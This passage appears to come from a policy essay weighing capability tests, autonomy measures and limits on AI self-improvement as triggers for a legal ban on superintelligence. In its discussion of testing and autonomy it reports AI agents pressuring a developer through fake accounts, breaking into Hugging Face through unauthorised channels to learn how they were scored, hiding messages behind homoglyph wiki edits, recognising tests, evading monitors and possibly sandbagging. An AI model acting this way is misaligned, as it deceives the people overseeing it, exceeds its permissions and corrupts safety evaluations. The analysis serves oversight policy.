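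A small number of large advances could still defeat the system. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden improvements on the scale of the transformer, and about different approaches to AI that need far less compute. A few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop such an approach. Existing AI models could help them, because the treaty lets people keep using those models. MIRI accepts that the restrictions would be harder to verify if AI systems that can do research were widely available. To enforce the research ban, governments might then have to monitor what people ask AI to do, as well as how much compute they use to train it.

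## Would capability tests work as the trigger?

A ban based on capability tests would not weaken as training methods improve, unlike a cap on compute, because it would outlaw a model for what it could do, regardless of how much compute a company used to train it. Tests can give good evidence that a model has a particular dangerous ability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one, and the ban would rely on them for both.

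### How testers build a test

A capability test needs a task, a way to score it, a comparison group and a threshold. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published in 2025, is a simple example. Its 322 questions are about practical problems in virology labs, such as working out why an experiment failed, and the score is the share answered correctly. The comparison group, virologists with internet access answering questions in their own specialities, averaged 22%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in 2026, according to an online summary of its results, *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*.

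A model can answer such questions better than a virologist and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Testers therefore also run uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without the AI. In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model and judge how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic used both methods on Mythos Preview, along with automated tests.

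Somebody then has to choose the threshold. In one automated test, Mythos Preview had to predict what biological sequences do. Its average result beat the 75th percentile of a group of leading American specialists but did not consistently match the 90th. A legal limit at the 75th percentile would have banned the model, a limit at the 90th might have allowed it, and there is no biological reason to prefer either.

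### How companies turn scores into thresholds

The leading companies have written thresholds into their own safety policies, which commit them to stronger precautions as their models become more dangerous. The table gives four examples.

| Company | Threshold | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon |
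| Anthropic | CB-2 | Replacing the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a new one |
| OpenAI | Critical (cybersecurity) | Finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploiting them without a person guiding each step |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift | Helping attackers enough to add to the harm they cause on a severe scale |

Anthropic's definitions come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a technical report that accompanied the model. OpenAI's definition comes from eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Google DeepMind's comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each danger level. Crossing it signals that a later version of the model might reach the danger level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for hacking but did not reach the danger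 level.

All four thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, and the company decides whether the model's test scores show that it could, so the thresholds are closer to a duty to drive carefully than to a speed limit. A company can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy.

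A company can usually still sell a model that passes a capability threshold. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and also during development for those at "Critical". GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for hacking, and OpenAI released it with restrictions. A ban that used that threshold would have outlawed a model that customers now use.

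The evidence against Astra would be persuasive in court. In one expert-led test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and used them to run commands on the computer outside the browser's protected area. Other experts could check the result, and nobody would need to argue about whether the test was realistic. If Astra had failed, the test would have shown only that these testers did not get it to succeed with the tools and time they had.

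### Could a court use a score for general intelligence?

A model could stay under the limit on every hacking and weapons test and still be close to superintelligence in other ways, so a ban might also need a measure of general ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for AGI, which it defines as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The measure gives up to ten points for each of ten abilities, taken from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities in psychology: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that scores 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

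This definition specifies which people an AI must match and at which tasks, which the bills of 2026 leave open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates several definitions of AGI, and it rates this one highly for fixing the ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can pass a system by picking the tests it does well on. But it also finds that the definition doesn't specify whether good performance under prompting is enough, an omission that a defence lawyer would raise immediately.

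Other critics object to the averaging. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new, however fast it works, and notes that many current models have this limitation.

Those critics worry about calling a system AGI too soon, but in a ban the greater risk is that a company would leave out one ability on purpose. A model that was perfect at everything else but could not process sound would score 90 and be legal under a limit of 95. A formula that penalised gaps more heavily would make this evasion easier. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, a single zero reduces the total to zero.

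The scale also stops at human level, so a superintelligence would score the same 100 as a system that only matched a well-educated adult in everything. A legislature could use the score to cap AI at or below AGI as a safety margin, but not to distinguish AGI from superintelligence.

American courts have already dealt with a test score used as a legal cutoff. Florida once refused to consider further evidence of intellectual disability from prisoners facing execution if their IQ score was above 70. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the state had to account for the test's margin of error and let prisoners like Hall present other evidence. The ruling was based on the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, so it would not protect an AI company, but a company whose model scored 91 against a limit of 90 would make the same argument about measurement.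 IQ tests also have decades of results from large samples behind them, which AGI tests lack. A judge could reasonably treat an AGI score as one piece of evidence, but it would be a weak basis for sending someone to prison.

### Testing before the model is finished

A capability test can be run only on a model that already exists. If possession is the offence, as it would be under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company might learn only from the test results that it had broken the law. A legislature could avoid this by requiring the company to stop training, secure the weights and tell the regulator after a positive result, and by making it a crime only to carry on.

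That would be fairer, but the model might be dangerous during testing. In a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also taking part in a safety exercise. A law that required more testing would therefore need strict rules on how testers isolate models.

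Companies can also test a model during training, using saved copies called snapshots. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. Google DeepMind aimed in its first framework, in 2024, to test after every sixfold increase. A regulator could require tests at such intervals and stop the training run if a snapshot came too close to the limit.

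Testing snapshots of a model would work best for abilities that grow steadily during the first large training run. A snapshot from that run hasn't had post-training, so it will probably do worse on a test than the finished model would. The testers could give each snapshot some post-training first, at extra cost, but they would have to guess which kind the company would eventually use. If much of a dangerous ability came from the final weeks of post-training, the regulator would need to test during those weeks too.

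Forecasts from smaller models could give an earlier warning. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI used models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute to predict, fairly accurately, GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But OpenAI's 2023 technical report also described a reasoning task on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The fine-tuning method that Snell and colleagues tested could predict some sudden jumps in ability, but not far ahead. A regulator might reasonably refuse permission for a training run because of a worrying forecast, but it would be harder for a prosecutor to convict someone for a model that didn't yet exist.

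### What a failed test can miss

A model may do badly on a test because the testers did not draw out its full ability. The simplest cause is safety training, since a model that refuses to answer gets no marks even if it could have answered correctly. Anthropic deals with this by also testing a version without safeguards. OpenAI counts some refusals as successes, which may overstate the model's ability, but that is safer than understating it.

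Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time. A tester who lets it try once will usually conclude that it can't do the task, but one who lets it try 100 times has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). Repeated attempts make little difference if each one takes a month in a laboratory, but they matter a great deal for hacking, where an attacker can often run thousands cheaply and check automatically which ones worked.

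Better software can also bring out abilities, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Davidson and colleagues reviewed such improvements in 2023, including better prompts and access to tools. Most of those they measured helped as much as multiplying training compute by five, and some as much as multiplying it by twenty. A model that passes a test in March may therefore have the forbidden ability by September, even if nobody has changed its weights.

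A ban would make this problem worse by giving companies a reason not to test thoroughly. A company that finds a dangerous ability now has to add safeguards, but under a ban it might lose the model and everything it spent on training. The law could require a minimum testing effort, such as a set number of attempts, a set budget and some extra training of the model on the task, and make companies repeat the tests as methods improved. Officials would have to keep raising the minimum, or it would soon fall behind what a determined attacker could do.

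### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use, even if no one intends it to. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately gave diesel cars a similar ability. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of its cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. The cars ran cleanly during the test, but on the road some produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

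*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. The problem has grown since. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, said that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

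A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested distorts results most when the test measures behaviour, meaning what the model would choose to do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, raised this concern in March about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In the AISI trials, models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether this was due to better training or recognition of the test. Better training would make customers safer, but if the models recognised the test, the results may reveal little about how they behave at work.

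Capability tests are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it is being tested, because the model would also have to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor.

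Researchers have had some success recovering abilities they had trained a model to hide, mainly when they could show it good examples of the task. Nobody could supply such examples for an ability that no human has. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems that can deceive humans, but such a system might also deceive its testers.

### Saturated tests and expert judgement

A test can also become too easy. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored within the range of the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as targets. Persuading a simulated person is poor evidence that a model could persuade a real one, but a law that banned any model reaching that score would still have made Mythos 5.1 illegal. If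 the law let the company dismiss the score, the company's judgement would decide whether the ban applied.

Other results leave similar room for disagreement. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

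In biology, Anthropic has become less sure of its conclusions as its models have improved. It decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and about Mythos 5.2 in November.

The November decision relied heavily on a trial with human teams. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of it. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

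Those figures suggest a large and growing benefit, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were or cited research that was only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very useful for reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so a better-equipped group might have done better.

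Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. A company could answer the first objection by publishing the deciding score before the trial. The second is harder to answer, especially when trials are small. If all 16 people in a trial fail at a dangerous task, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%, with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the company would need about 300 people, and few experts in these fields are available.

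METR found a more general weakness in Anthropic's evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Limited capability will become a weaker reason for reassurance as models improve, and a ban on superintelligence has to work for models that are capable of catastrophic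 harm.

### An invented example

Even a fairly accurate test will flag mostly safe models when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose companies submit 50 models to a regulator and one of them is dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. It will flag an average of 4.9 safe models and 0.8 dangerous ones, so only about one flag in seven will be right. The dangerous model will also pass one time in five.

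The regulator could use a stricter threshold, or flag any model that fails either of two such tests. These figures are invented too.

| Test | Safe models flagged | Share of flags that are right | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (catches 80%, clears 90%) | 4.9 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 5 |
| Stricter threshold (catches 95%, clears 60%) | 19.6 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 20 |
| Either of two original tests, if their errors are independent | 9.3 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 25 |

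Two tests look like the best choice, but only if they fail for different reasons. If a model passes the first because it detected that it was being tested, it may well pass the second for the same reason. The second test would then add false alarms but catch few models that the first missed.

False alarms matter less if a flag leads only to an investigation. Six investigations are manageable, but it would be hard to defend a law that destroyed six companies' models to stop one dangerous model. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem when the harm is irreversible. If companies built five dangerous models over several years, and each had an independent one-in-five chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one would pass is about 67%.

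These calculations also work only if the regulator knows how accurate its test is. A hospital can learn how often a cancer test misses a tumour by following patients for years. To learn how often its test misses a superintelligence, the regulator would need to try it on a number of systems already known to be superintelligent.

### Why use tests at all?

Supporters of testing can reply that capability tests track danger more closely than any alternative. A good test would have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 took less compute to train. It could also allow a huge but harmless model and catch a small dangerous one, and nobody would have to predict how fast algorithms will improve.

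This reply is strong for hacking, where testers can watch a model succeed, and reasonable for weapons, where experts can at least judge how much help a model gives. It is much weaker for loss of control. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on safety tests. She worries that people talk about auditors "verifying" safety when the science auditors would need is not yet developed enough.

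### What independent testers could improve

Outside testers could reduce some of these errors. American researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road instead of in an official laboratory. For AI, the equivalent would be studying how models behave in ordinary use inside the company. METR (2026) now prefers regular assessments of a whole company to testing each model at release. METR also reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses.

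Independent evaluators now have better access. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they assess.

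A law could go further and stop companies from choosing their own testers. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement, keep its test questions secret and set the threshold scores before anyone saw the results.

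The public would still have to take much of the evidence on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the testers had extensive access and could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative because, it said, the details could help other AI developers move faster. A regulator could demand the same evidence by law, but publishing it in full might help other companies build the models the regulator wanted to prevent.

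## Would measures of autonomy or self-improvement work as the trigger?

Autonomy and self-improvement are closer to what supporters of a ban fear than training compute is. But both come in degrees, companies already profit from both, and measuring either takes experts months. Lawmakers would find it easier to restrict what a company does with a new model, for example by barring its use in AI research for a fixed period, though the company could still get around this by labeling some of that research as other work.

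### Why autonomy matters

A model that only answers questions depends on people to act on its answers, and they can decline. An agent takes the steps itself, so it can get far into a mistake or a hostile plan before anyone notices. Most accounts of how people might lose control of AI involve long sequences of actions, such as copying a model's weights to outside computers, earning money to pay for chips and hiding the traces. An AI system would need intelligence to plan these steps, and freedom and persistence to carry them out.

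Intelligence without autonomy is dangerous in other ways. A terrorist could use a passive model to learn how to make a pathogen, for instance. A trigger based on autonomy would therefore cover loss of control much better than misuse.

Aguirre rejects "human-level AI" as a definition of AGI because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks this combination makes people very effective, and that AI with all three would let companies replace people wholesale.

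*Keep the Future Human* gives tests for strong autonomy, generality, and intelligence in its appendixes. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform multi-step tasks without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars pass this test and GPT-4 fails. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks nobody specifically trained the system for, so GPT-4 passes and AlphaFold fails. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 pass, but GPT-4 fails.

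Aguirre then sorts systems into five tiers. Several require a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
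| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, and safeguards such as a permanent off switch |
| RT-4 | Above 10<sup>27</sup> training operations, or 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In Aguirre's scheme, autonomy helps decide who needs permission, but the ban itself depends on compute. Today's best coding agents probably belong in tier RT-3, since they finish long tasks alone and o3, an older model, already passed the intelligence test. A ban on everything in that tier would have covered products that companies now rely on.

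The tiers also treat each property as either strong or weak, which produces some odd results. MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, counts as strong in both generality and intelligence. Its developers would have to register it with the government, although it can only play games.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of autonomy. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from a few seconds' work to more than a day's. METR pays skilled people to do many of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For many of the longest tasks, it relies on estimated times.

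METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models complete nearly all the short tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which it succeeds half the time), and *k* determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on it. A model might take an hour over a task that takes a person all day.

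In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, compared with about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only 1 hour 3 minutes. Those two Opus figures imply that *k* is about 0.53, which can be used to roughly estimate its horizons at other success rates.

| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 95% | About 3 minutes |
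| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 25% | About 116 hours |

A statute would therefore have to name a success rate as well as a number of hours. An employer who wants reliable work cares about the high success rates at the top of the table, but someone worried about an AI system escaping has more reason to look at the low ones at the bottom, because an escape has to succeed only once. The evidence is weakest for those low rates, since METR has few tasks long enough to measure them.

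Even the 50% figure is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky results could change the estimate a lot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) later warned in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

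Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive and slow. At $100 an hour, METR would have to pay one person about $200,000 to do a task that takes a working year, and the model would be out of date by the time the person finished.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear goals, a computer can usually score the result, and the model doesn't have to deal with colleagues or customers. When Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, none met the standard for employees, which suggests that horizons for messier work are shorter. A company could argue that a long horizon in programming shows little about autonomy elsewhere.

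### What horizon could a statute name?

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the trend, because it matters little whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. That is good advice for planning, but a criminal court would have to decide whether a particular model exceeded the limit.

The next table projects two trends forward from the February estimate. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, but results from more recent models suggest that it now doubles about every three and a half.

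| Limit at 50% success | Date reached if the horizon doubles every 3.5 months | Date reached if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | Already passed | Already passed |
| One working week (40 hours) | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| One working month (167 hours) | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | March 2028 | April 2030 |

A legislature could justify choosing a month on the grounds that many research projects take at least that long, so a model with a shorter horizon would probably need people to connect its pieces of work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) treated months-long research projects as an important level for similar reasons, and noted that some economic models predict automated research could compress years of progress into months. But the measurements don't show that danger begins at 167 hours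 rather than at 100 or 500.

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon covers about 14 months of progress on the faster trend. A regulator that wanted to be nearly sure of catching every model with a horizon above a month would have to set its working limit far lower, within the range of products already on sale. Customers also pay for longer horizons because an agent that can finish a larger task needs less supervision, so a limit on autonomy would forbid the improvement they most want.

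### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR tests one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run many together. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another broke into Hugging Face together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

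The underlying model's time horizon would be a poor measure of what such a group could do. If 1,200 agents each completed eight hours' worth of human work, together they would do 9,600 hours' worth, or nearly five working years. Not every project can be divided this way, because some steps have to wait for others, but searching a network for weaknesses can be divided very well. A model could therefore stay under a one-month limit while copies of it together carried out a much larger project.

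The agents' permissions also mattered, because the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had successfully cut them off from the internet. A law on autonomy could therefore apply to a whole deployment, including how many agents run at once, whether they can exchange messages, which passwords they hold and which actions need a person's approval. Companies choose these settings, and an inspector could read most of them from the computer system.

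The settings may not show what the agents can do. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. They made some edits under the administrator's name with one Latin letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Nobody listing the agents' means of communication beforehand would have thought to include that wiki. An inspector would have to try to break the isolation, as well as read the company's description of it.

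### "Ban RSI"

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the most likely place to find a natural line, because a feedback loop can change from dying out to accelerating at a definite point. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965, an "intelligence explosion" in which advanced machines would design still better ones.

Representative Greg Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X on 6 November 2026. In an interview for the podcast *Machine Gods*, which NPR released five days later, he called for a "skinny bill" that would stop RSI until people had better control of the situation, and he thought it might attract Republican votes. Drafters could take little of the wording from his existing bill with Sanders. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, relying instead on a list of precursor traits.

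A short bill would need its own definition, and AI has been helping with AI research for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer contributed stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, as models began working alone for longer. The table shows how this could continue.

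| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Suggests the next lines of code | Write, run and correct the program |
| Coding agent | Writes, runs and corrects code | Set each task and check the result |
| Automated researcher | Designs experiments and interprets them | Set goals and choose which results to pursue |
| Supervised loop | Does nearly all the work on its successor | Approve the main steps |
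| Closed loop | Builds its successor, which then does the same | Nothing |

Leading companies are now somewhere between the second and third rows. The danger may not begin at the last row, although that row looks like a clear boundary. A feedback loop could accelerate while people still approved every step. A loop that ran without people could also slow down if it ran short of chips or data, which sceptics such as Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, consider serious obstacles. The natural line therefore depends on the strength of the loop rather than on whether a person is involved, and nobody can observe that strength directly.

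### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the self-improvement loop was published on 5 November 2026. METR had stationed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

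METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

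When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, Anthropic might prepare its models less for particular benchmarks than its rivals do.

Some of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change of pace. That may help explain why Epoch AI's index of released models still rises in nearly a straight line.

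METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence that the loop has begun to matter, but it doesn't show that the loop can already sustain itself. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions.

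### A limit on the share of research tasks

A law could forbid a company to let AI complete more than, say, half of its research tasks without human help. EconoTimes reported OpenAI estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The estimated success rate ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of work, so OpenAI could be over a 50% limit for one kind of research and well under it for another.

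These shares also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, so the success rate could fall even while AI does more of the research.

Managers could also change the figure by dividing tasks differently. Suppose agents do nine of the ten tasks in a project and a person does the tenth. If the manager divides the person's task into 11 small ones, the agents' share drops from 90% to 45%, although nobody's work has changed. Weighting each task by the time a person would need would prevent this, but someone would have to estimate those times, and the company knows the work best.

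### A limit on the speed-up

A limit on how much AI accelerates research would be closer to the danger. Anthropic has already tried to judge itself by such a figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company expressed less certainty in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

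METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In November, after reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but under a criminal law it could determine whether executives went to prison.

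People also mean different things by a speed-up. METR's factor of two compares Anthropic's progress now with its progress in an earlier period. If AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without that extra help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace, so AI sped it up by a factor of only about 1.7. A law based on how much AI speeds up research would need to specify which comparison to use.

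Other measures give much higher figures. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reported on an internal test in which each model tries to make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The result is impressive, but it covers only one task and doesn't mean that research as a whole went 52 times faster.

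Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that a claimed fourfold productivity gain should mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, and judged this very unlikely.

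An experiment could settle some of this by randomly assigning tasks to people with and without AI. But METR (2026) found that developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without it. If they leave out the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate AI's effect. Staff surveys avoid this problem, but METR (2026) thought an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people judge their own speed badly.

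### A requirement for human approval

Lawmakers could instead ban any loop that runs without human approval. The law could list decisions that a named person must approve, such as starting a large training run, changing what the training rewards, or giving a new model access to more chips. This would be much easier to check, because an inspector could ask for the person's signature.

The signature would not guarantee much control, though. If AI needs 30 days to build its successor and a manager takes one day to approve it, the approval slows the loop by about 3%. The manager may also rely on an AI summary of work that no person has read. If agents produce eight times as much code and reviewers have no extra time, a change that once got 16 minutes of review will get two.

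A stricter law could require the manager to understand what they approved. Inspectors could ask how the new model differed from the old one and why it was safe. That would make rubber-stamping harder, but somebody would have to judge the manager's answers, and that judgment might depend more on the manager's skill at explaining than on how dangerous the model was.

### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a way to avoid some of these problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause but includes speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. He treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum, from routine uses, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He wants the law to draw a line somewhere between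 the two.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei suggesting an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Under this proposal, a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

Amodei's trigger concerns one use of the model, so a company could still have the model and test it. Officials would mainly need to know whether anyone had used it for the forbidden work. They would not need to decide whether it was superintelligent or calculate how much it accelerated research.

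The wait would also limit the loop directly. If each generation had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, at most about four generations a year could build on one another, however fast the AI worked. A 60-day wait would allow about six. This limit would matter little while companies took many months to produce each model, but a great deal if AI cut that time to a few weeks. However, the rule would not limit the size of each improvement, and the company could keep using its previous model during the wait.

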